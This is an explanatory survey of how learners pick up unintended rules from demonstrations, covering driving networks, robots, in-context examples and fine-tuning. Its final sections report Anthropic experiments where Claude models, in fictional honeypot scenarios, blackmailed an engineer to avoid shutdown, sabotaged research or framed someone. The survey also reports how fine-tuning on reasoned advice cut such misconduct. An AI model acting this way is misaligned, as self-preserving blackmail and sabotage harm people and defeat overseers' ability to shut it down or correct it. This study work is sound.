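This mistake is usually called causal confusion, a name from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They imagine two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, and the second's have the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake only when the light is on.

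Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds in every 20. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterward, so it predicts 198 of every 200 frames correctly. When the network drives, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. It has not learned the driver's actual rule, which is to brake for pedestrians.

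*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the error in terms of two probabilities. With the numbers above, the driver is braking in 95% of the frames that show the light on. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would still brake at the usual rate of 10%. Behavior cloning learns the first probability, but a car needs the second to decide when to brake.

Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because the light is on during braking in those too. The light stops being a reliable cue for braking only when the network drives, because its own actions then determine what it sees next.

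Extra information can make a driving network worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and others trained networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave some of them the car's recent path as well.

| | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

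The networks that were given the recent path predicted the expert's driving better but drove worse, although the number of collisions varied a lot. This is probably because the path shows what the driver has just done, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Without the previous action, the network's score approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the network needed many more demonstrations to score as well or never did, although in Pong it predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

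### Acting or asking

De Haan and colleagues address this problem by testing the possible causes. If the learner sees *n* features, any of which may influence the expert, there are 2^*n* possible sets of causes. They train one network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of features at each training step and indicating which ones remain.

They then look for the right set of features in one of two ways. The learner can act using different sets and compare the total reward, which gradually shows whether using each feature helps or hurts. Alternatively, an expert can say what to do in the situations where the different versions of the network disagree most.

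By acting, the learner found the true causes on two simple control tasks within tens of attempts, while a rival method needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well on one of them. Acting also undid the damage from the added number in Pong and another Atari game, and it helped in a third. Asking the expert worked on the two simple tasks and took far fewer questions than the standard method of consulting an expert, but it failed on the Atari games.

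Learning by acting and learning by asking the expert would also treat a rule with no visible use differently. Suppose the expert stops at a red light on an empty road at night. If the reward counts only distance and crashes, a car that ignores the light scores higher, so a learner that tests causes by acting will tend to discard the light. An expert shown the same scene would say to brake. Asking can recover a requirement that has no visible use, if the expert's answers match how they would drive.

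This remedy is now mainly of historical interest. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the remedy's inventors tested it only in simplified settings where they had planted the misleading feature. The 2020 paper addresses only one misleading feature, the expert's previous action, and its method doesn't require the learner to act or query an expert during training.

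*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls learning the wrong cue "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Some driving networks learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some general-purpose robot models tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Researchers also disagree about why these failures happen. Some attribute them to small errors that lead the robot into situations the expert never encountered, rather than to confusion about what caused the expert's actions.

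### An agent that follows a bad guide

A learner can make a similar mistake even when it gets a reward for doing the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. In a simulated world full of obstacles, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner disappeared.

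The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite the penalties and scored far worse than if it had moved at random. It could see the points it was losing, so it had enough information to stop following and look for the right order.

The agent treated following its partner as required. In training, following was only a means to an end, and it worked because the partner knew the order. Since the partner was never wrong, the agent did equally well whether it had learned "visit the spheres in the right order" or, in DeepMind's (2022) words, "follow the red agent". Shah and colleagues at DeepMind don't claim that the agent represented such a goal internally, only that its behavior fits one.

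The reward was correct throughout training, but it never penalized the agent for trusting its partner. One suggested fix is to train with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that trusting a partner is sometimes penalized. Variety did help in another of Shah and colleagues' tests, where an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields once the monsters were gone, but one trained on 100-step games did not. However, designers have to guess in advance which of the things that stay constant in training will later change.

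### Asking the teacher to mark what mattered

A teacher can say which parts of the scene matter instead of varying it. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot arm learning to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, "reach for the cup" and "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" both fit every demonstration, as does any mixture of the two. If someone then moves the bowl 30 cm farther away, a robot that gives the two rules equal weight will miss the cup by 15 cm. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place can't correct this error.

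In CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and describes the task aloud while demonstrating it, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Training has two stages:

1. Software finds the marked and named objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. A network learns from these masked images to predict both the positions of the markers and the teacher's actions.
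2. A second network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so that the robot can later work without markers or spoken instructions.

Dai and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with misleading cues built into the demonstrations. In the cooking task, the robot had to stir vegetables but scoop meat. During training, vegetables in the pan always came with a tomato can nearby, and meat with a sauce bottle. In the demonstrations of the other three tasks, the robot pressed a button that always had a yellow cup behind it, picked up a cup that always had a bowl in front of it, and pulled a bowl that always contained a plastic eggplant. The robot learned from 10 demonstrations of pressing the button and 20 of each of the other tasks. In the tests, where the irrelevant objects moved around, CIVIL did significantly better than two other methods. One of these, which also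 received images with the relevant objects picked out, succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task.

Ten volunteers then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each volunteer spent five minutes on each method, giving about nine demonstrations with CIVIL's markers and speech and about 11 with plain behavior cloning. Dai and colleagues pooled the volunteers' data and trained each method on seven minutes' worth, or 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for behavior cloning. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with behavior cloning.

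Some of that gain probably has little to do with misleading cues. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot failed to pick it up in 48% of tests when trained with behavior cloning and 15% when trained with CIVIL. Dai and colleagues credit the markers with making the robot more precise. The cooking task is better evidence that CIVIL stops a robot from relying on the wrong object.

CIVIL relies on teachers to know what influenced them and mention all of it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an object or name an irrelevant one. Forgetting could be the worse error, because the software blacks out anything the teacher doesn't mention. If a teacher always checks a warning light on the coffee machine but never mentions it, the robot may learn to ignore the light and so miss a rule. The shop manager who had never noticed the rule about first names would be a poor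 teacher for the same reason.

With CIVIL, a teacher can mark a feature as important without explaining why, so the robot can learn a custom. If a teacher marked a cup's handle and always turned it toward the guest, the robot would learn to turn it too. But it would also learn the teacher's harmless habits with the handle, because the training doesn't distinguish habits from requirements. CIVIL also doesn't use words about manner, such as "carefully".

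### Finding a plan that explains the demonstration

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that tries to work out for itself, from one to three demonstrations, what the demonstrator meant to do, such as putting the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. It expresses its answer as a short computer program, which can include goals, the order in which to reach them, and constraints to respect along the way. In a new kitchen, the robot applies the program to the objects there and plans its own movements.

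A vision-language model first proposes several programs, which the system scores using Bayes' rule. Calculating exactly how likely the demonstrations are under each program would take too long, so a planner approximates this in three steps. It first checks that the demonstration satisfies the program. It then works out other ways to carry out the same program, and lowers the score if the demonstrator passed up an easier one. A detour therefore counts as evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct plan was available. Finally, the planner estimates how surprising the demonstration would be without each requirement in the program. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the cycle repeats.

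The third step lets the system find requirements that serve no goal. Suppose one in 20 of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster happens to keep the mug upright throughout. A demonstration in which the mug stays upright is then 20 times as likely if the program requires this as if it doesn't. With a prior of 1%, the probability of the requirement rises to about 17% after one such demonstration and 99% after three. The calculation is the same as for the first names in the shop's emails, and it doesn't depend on whether keeping the mug upright is useful.

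It has the same weakness, because the one-in-20 figure comes from movements generated by the planner rather than by people. If people keep mugs upright nine times out of ten from habit, three demonstrations should raise the probability that keeping the mug upright is required only from 1% to about 1.4%.

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 two-dimensional tasks, many of them arbitrary, such as putting the largest triangle in the top right corner and then all the others in the bottom left. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which the robot did what the demonstrator intended, with and without the planner's scoring.

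| Tasks and demonstrations | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, 1 demonstration | 30 | 19 |
| Spatial tasks, 3 demonstrations | 59 | 22 |
| Tasks that add counting or conditions, 3 demonstrations | 24 | 14 |

The second and third demonstrations helped the system much more when it used the scoring than when it didn't. People who watched the same videos did better than the system but were also often wrong. With three demonstrations, the system identified the correct rule more often than people did with one.

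The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks. It found the right program for three of them, whether it saw one demonstration or three. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the scoring, its plans were correct 10% of the time after three demonstrations, and it never found the right program. These percentages cover only planning, and the robot also missed or dropped objects when it carried out the plans.

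Like the literal learner in the coloured-tile game, the system assumes that the demonstrator is doing the task fairly efficiently. So it could mistake a clumsy detour, or the loops people make when trying to teach, for a goal. It also can't find a requirement that the model doesn't propose or the planner can't represent. The planner can represent picking up, moving and placing objects and keeping them upright, but it couldn't represent a custom of setting the mug down gently.

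Even a correct program doesn't show why something is required. The teacher may keep the mug upright to avoid spilling coffee or because tipping a mug is rude. A robot carrying an empty mug would need to know the reason, since only the second would still apply.

### Tea bags, loose tea and matcha

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current robots keep the purpose of a demonstration when they can't copy its details. The test has four levels. In one example, a robot watches a video of a person steeping a tea bag. At the first level, the robot has the same objects in the same places and can copy the movement. At the second, the tea bag has moved. At the third, the robot has loose tea instead, and at the fourth it has only matcha powder, which it must mix rather than steep.

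The researchers tested nine models in simulation and four of them on a real robot. The next table shows the percentage of real-robot trials that human judges counted as successful. The models had trained on up to 45 other tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each test task.

| Model | Same scene | Objects moved | Similar object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
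| XSkill | 53 | 57 | 56 | 29 |
| ACT | 37 | 37 | 33 | 33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 33 | 37 | 29 | 25 |
| Average | 42 | 42 | 39 | 29 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that using a different kind of object for the same purpose is the main obstacle. The averages support this, but about two thirds of the final drop in the average comes from XSkill, the best model on the first three levels. ACT did no worse with a different kind of object than with a similar one.

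The extra training also covered all four levels equally, so a robot that succeeded at the fourth hadn't necessarily inferred the purpose from the video. Robots that had only the video, without the ten demonstrations, did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in simulation, and the best real-robot result was XSkill's 29%. These failures may come from a lack of skill as well as a lack of understanding, since a robot may recognize that the person wants tea but be unable to mix matcha.

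The levels measure how much of the demonstration the robot can keep in the new scene, which can differ from how much the teacher would require. A robot that serves matcha succeeds at the fourth level, even though some hosts would rather serve nothing than the wrong tea.

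## Language models given ambiguous examples in a prompt

A robot that learns by behavior cloning has to be trained on its demonstrations before it can use them, but a language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and the shop's email assistant has to learn this way. As with any prompt, the model estimates how likely each possible next piece of text is. If the prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the most likely text after another review is whichever of the two words fits it. The model doesn't retain the task for the next conversation, so someone has to supply the examples again.

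A handful of examples usually fits more than one rule, so the result depends on which rule the model already favors. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rules two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 favored. Both models are long outdated, but the study's design is still the clearest way to test this.

### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

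In one test, Si and colleagues gave a language model a prompt containing eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. The labels fit both a rule based on sentiment and a rule based on subject. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 reviews for which the two rules give different labels, such as praise for a restaurant, and counted how often its answers followed each rule. A model with no preference would follow each rule half the time.

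The examples are equally probable under both rules, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they started. The answers therefore show the model's prior.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on four tasks: judging sentiment, spotting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each task, they tested the feature that normally determines the correct answer against another feature, such as the text's length, its final punctuation mark, or the religion a comment mentions.

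Both models generally had a strong preference for sentiment over the alternatives, but neither had a clear preference with toxic comments. On the two text-comparison tasks, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features, such as whether the texts share words, while the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions tended to follow the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that this extra training may have included similar tasks.

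A preference for the usual task helps users who want that task, but someone who wanted the reviews sorted by subject would get them sorted by sentiment, even though all their examples were correct.

### Four ways to correct the model

Si and colleagues tried four corrections to steer the models toward one feature or the other. The first replaced the labels 0 and 1 with descriptive words, such as "short" and "long". The second put an instruction at the top of the prompt. The third added an explanation to each example, such as that the answer is 1 because the review ends with an exclamation mark. The fourth replaced half of the examples with ones that fit only the intended rule. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the intended feature without any correction, then the change in percentage points for each correction.

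| | Original, toward usual feature | Instruction-tuned, toward usual feature | Original, toward other feature | Instruction-tuned, toward other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Telling label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

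The columns for the usual feature leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost every time.

The last column is the most interesting because there the researchers were working against the model's preference. Explanations raised the share of intended answers from 30.5% to 64.3%. Disambiguating examples raised it only to 51.6%, barely above what a model with no preference would score, even though eight of the 16 examples contradicted the rule the model favored.

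If labels are always right, one disambiguating example is enough to eliminate the unintended rule. If a learner instead expects one label in ten to be wrong, each disambiguating example is nine times as likely under the intended rule as under the unintended one. Eight of them multiply the odds in favor of the intended rule by about 43 million, so a learner that started out 1,000 to 1 against it would still end up almost certain of it.

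GPT-3 evidently did not weigh the examples this way. Si and colleagues connect the result to the idea that in-context learning works partly by recognizing a familiar task and only partly by working out how the labels depend on the text. On that view, a sentence about exclamation marks helps the model recognize the right task more than eight informative labels do.

Some of the shortfall may have occurred simply because the instruction-tuned model was bad at judging certain features. When the task was to compare two sentences, informative label words raised its use of genre (government text or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%, but slightly lowered its use of length and of word overlap. If the model couldn't tell which sentence was longer, labels indicating that length mattered would have helped little.

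### Examples that rule out the other reading

Newer models also depend heavily on which examples they get. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "capital".

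They tested this with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The models had to name the sport associated with a country. *Identifying* examples used a distinctive national or traditional sport, which points to one rule. *Ambiguous* examples used a sport whose connection with the country could be explained by several rules. The test questions were the same in both conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

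| Number of examples | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |

Going from two examples to eight helped both models a great deal when the examples were identifying, but made little difference when they were ambiguous. The larger model's apparent decline with more ambiguous examples is about the size of the variation between runs.

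A model that names a different sport may have found a rule that fits every example but isn't the one the researchers intended, so a low score with ambiguous examples does not necessarily mean bad reasoning. In a second task, about people, ambiguous examples lowered accuracy much less, presumably because the intended rule was easier to guess. With eight ambiguous examples, the 235B model got 64.8% right, compared with 84.5% for identifying examples.

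Tong and colleagues also built a version in which they could calculate how much evidence each example provides. The hidden rule is to add, subtract or multiply two numbers and take the remainder after division by 17. The example "0 and 0 give 0" fits all three rules, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many times it is repeated. For some other pairs, the three rules give different answers, which makes the examples identifying. The examples follow the true rule 95% of the time and otherwise give one of the 16 other answers at random. A correct answer to an identifying pair is therefore 304 times as likely under the true rule as under either rival. The researchers trained small networks on this problem. After eight examples, the networks had an error of 45% when about a quarter of the examples were identifying, and 6% when all of them were.

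### Correct examples with misleading wording

An example can also make a model perform worse even when it is correct and fits the intended rule. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labeled film reviews and an explicit instruction to judge sentiment. They then reworded some reviews to reverse the sentiment and corrected the labels to match. For example, "I can say" that a film is wonderful became "I can't say" that it is, and the label changed from positive to negative. They tested the models on ordinary reviews, and the next table gives the percentage that each model judged correctly.

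| Model | No examples | 32 ordinary examples | Half reworded | All reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With 32 correct but reworded examples, Llama-2-7B did little better than random guessing and far worse than with no examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model takes the reversal between wording and sentiment as part of the rule. The reworded examples fit the rule "judge the sentiment", but they also fit a rule like "answer the opposite of what the nice words suggest", which fails on ordinary reviews.

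To check that they had not simply confused the models about the task, the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as the sun rising in the east. Llama-2-7B still got 85.6% right when all 32 examples used neutral facts.

The reversal is an incidental feature that all the examples share, like the rain in the shop's emails. The same remedy helps, since keeping half of the reviews ordinary prevented most of the damage. The position of the ordinary examples can also matter. When Qiu and colleagues reworded 28 of the 32 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% with the reworded ones in random positions, but 58.1% with all of them at the end, closest to the question.

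The rewording barely affected the performance of the largest recent models. But the task was easy, and the prompt named it. When the researchers added distracting facts to eight worked examples of hard logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

### A rule applied where it does not hold

Much stronger models have trouble telling which cases a rule covers. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. They took 200 of the theories from internet pseudoscience and made up the rest in the same style.

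In one question, a user presents a personal theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final speed divided by time. Three worked examples apply the formula. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons. Real physics uses the change in speed, so the correct answer is 4 × 6 / 3 = 8 newtons.

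The following table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the correct answer and the percentage on which it gave the theory's answer. The last column shows correct answers as a share of these two kinds of answer, leaving out unrelated mistakes.

| Model | Correct answer | Theory's answer | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6 | 40.4 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 44.8 |
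| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4 | 56.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 81.9 | 13.6 |

The worked examples misled the models more than the user's claims did. In smaller Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the share of correct answers by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by about 8.

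Some of these answers are not clear mistakes. Someone who explains a theory, works through three cases and asks about a fourth may well want to know what the theory predicts. The question does ask for the actual force on a real object, but a model that answers 24 may have misinterpreted the request rather than made an error in physics. The automatic scoring also slightly understated the models' accuracy. In a sample of responses that mentioned both answers, it missed 7 of the 54 that a person had judged correct.

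How much a model should trust examples also depends on their subject. The shop's assistant should not believe a formula just because three emails use it. But if three emails greet customers by first name, no outside source could show that greeting to be wrong, because the shop's own practice determines the right greeting. A model that distrusted examples in general would miss rules like this.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid that by retraining models on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the demonstrated rule applied to the question. This raised Qwen3-14B's share of correct answers from 24.1% to 36.9%, and the model also got better at following examples that did apply. When prompts stated that a rule applied, calling it private instead of official changed only about 3% of the retrained Qwen3-8B's answers, so that model had not merely learned to reject anything that sounded unofficial.

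### Agents that reuse their own successes

Many language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, save a written procedure from each past success and put the most similar ones into the prompt for a new task. Suppose the shop's assistant once responded to a refund request by looking up the purchase date and sending a refusal. When another customer asks for a refund after 40 days because of a safety recall, the request looks much like the first, and the stored procedure leads the assistant to call the wrong tool.

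In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied situations like this, where a task resembles a past success but needs a different tool. They took the model's scores just before it named a tool and compared the score for a wrong tool with the score for the best alternative, either the right tool or no tool. The scores are logarithmic, so a lead of 7.31 means the wrong tool is about 1,500 times as probable as the alternative.

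That was the wrong tool's average lead without any stored procedures. Putting two of them in the prompt raised the lead to 10.71, making the wrong tool about 45,000 times as probable as the alternative. The researchers then added notes to each procedure on when it applies, what the warning signs are, what to avoid and how to recover. The lead fell to 2.26, which still left the wrong tool about ten times as probable. Padding the prompt with the same amount of other text reduced the lead only to between 5 and 7.

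The notes drew partly on failed attempts at similar tasks. Like demonstrations from people who never break a rule, a record of only successes doesn't show where the procedure would have stopped working.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often agents completed 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

| Model | No stored procedures | Plain procedures | Procedures with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
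| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Stating the limits helped every model, but for the largest one the gain over plain procedures was three tasks out of 168. The full system also gave the agent a hint after each failed step, and the hints account for some of the gains. Without them, Qwen3-8B completed 29.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with no stored procedures. With notes only on when a procedure applies, Qwen3-32B completed 60.1%, fewer than with plain procedures.

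All of these models ran with extended reasoning turned off to keep the comparison simple. An agent that reasons before acting might detect more of the mismatches without help.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Small models may even copy a step that the prompt marks as a failure. When a tool call fails, agent software usually adds the call and the error message to the prompt and lets the model try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested this practice on six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, the models chose among four calls, including the one that had just failed. The average probability of choosing that call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

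Gumaan tested whether the models had misunderstood the error message by replacing it with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The effect was still 83% as large, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the prompt.

Telling the models not to repeat a failed call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same prompt that had led to the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong (for instance, that an argument to the calendar tool had the wrong format) removed 76% of the effect.

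Within each family of models, the problem was milder in the larger ones. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters and warns against extrapolating, so the result may not hold for the agents that most companies use.

### Finding a pattern and knowing what to do with it

These experiments require three abilities that are easy to confuse. A model must find a pattern in the examples, judge whether it is the intended one, and judge which new cases it covers.

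Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that small models can identify the correct pattern in a prompt's examples and still not use it. The models had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words from a few examples, one of which was wrong. The wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and still lowered it when seven other examples contradicted it. When it turned a right answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer used the wrong example's operation 81% of the time. Yet the researchers could detect both operations in the network's intermediate layers.

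Current models are good at finding patterns, and larger models do better. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on a standard set of 2,040 questions about following examples. The smallest model they tested answered 44.9% correctly, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, answered 72.3% correctly.

The models did not also get better at judging a rule's scope. Across the same range of models, the share of correct answers on the false theories fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, but it still followed the false theory on two in five questions, so nobody has yet shown that current models can reliably judge scope without being told where a rule stops.

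The evidence is mixed on whether language models can judge which rule the examples are intended to show. Large models resisted being misled by the reworded film reviews, but the prompt in that test named the task, and the intended reading was the ordinary one. When the intended rule is arbitrary, even strong models add rules of their own, as they did in the simulated communities of *NormGym*.

When the examples fit more than one rule, a good assistant would notice and ask which one was intended. The experiments with ambiguous examples could not show whether a model would do this, because Si and colleagues scored only a choice between two labels, and Tong and colleagues told the models to give a single answer.

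## Language models trained on examples of good conduct

A developer who wants examples to have a lasting effect can use them for *fine-tuning* instead of putting them in a prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights. AI companies teach models much of their conduct this way, including what to refuse. Anything the model learns from the examples, intended or not, can then affect how it behaves with all its users.

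### What fine-tuning rewards

During fine-tuning on example responses, software calculates how probable the model would have made each token (a word or part of a word) in the example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sum includes every token in the response, and it weights the tokens in a remark about the weather the same as those in a statement of company policy. It is zero only if the model was certain to write exactly that response.

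Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on replies that its manager wrote during a rainy week. Before training, the model has a 90% chance of refusing a late refund, as most shops would, and a 5% chance of mentioning rain. If each counts as a single choice, raising both chances to 99% reduces the loss by 0.10 for the refusal and by 2.99 for the rain. The reduction is about 30 times as large for the rain because training most changes the behavior that the model was least likely to produce.

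In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to simple math problems, written in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals to answer ordinary chat requests unrelated to math. A developer who wanted only the capitals could not have conveyed that through these examples, because every one had both features.

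### Ten thousand refusals

Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving as agents. In fictional scenarios, some models had blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to fix this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 with *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The honeypots gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

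The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave, and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right behavior in a situation similar to those in the tests.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, work within established rules, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted this instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation at more length, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

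In a third set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should choose it, and suggests ways to make approval faster.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Size in tokens | Honeypot misconduct |
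|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much honeypot data. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, while training on honeypots had not reduced misconduct in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the experiment comparing advice with honeypots is better evidence.

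The 10,000 refusals were underspecified demonstrations because they fit both the rule "do not harm people to reach your goal" and the narrower rule "do not take the bait in stories like this one". The advice examples contain no bait, so the narrower rule would not help a model predict the responses. The advice may therefore have worked partly because it ruled out the narrower rule, and not only because it contained reasons.

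Kutasov and colleagues found another feature that had stayed constant by accident. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no software tools. In the honeypots, the model acted as an agent with tools, and it seems to have treated the rules it followed in chat as optional there. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied background instructions to the chats, without changing the users' requests. The tools were useless for those requests, but honeypot results improved slightly faster during training.

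### What the reasons contributed

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behavior makes sense. Their best evidence comes from removing steps from the procedure that produced the advice examples. In that procedure, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Claude was then shown the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer.

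Skipping the revision of the question raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error. Skipping the rewriting of the answer raised it to 19%, little better than no training. The first answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so the benefit depended almost entirely on the final rewrite.

But a rewrite that adds reasons may also improve the advice, make the tone more careful or remove a bad suggestion. The same doubt applies to the honeypots. In a sample refusal written without the extra instruction, the assistant also justifies refusing by saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the sample written with the instruction, it discusses ethics at more length, but it also acts differently, planning to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

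The researchers could have isolated the effect of the reasons by deleting them from the rewritten answers, keeping the advice, and training another model on the result. Without that comparison, the experiments show that models learn more from better responses, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reasons. Explanations helped GPT-3 when Si and colleagues added them to examples in a prompt, but those explanations, too, both named the intended feature and gave a reason.

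The experiments used mid-sized and small Claude models and a few invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers' models may respond differently, and that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

### Insecure code and broader harm

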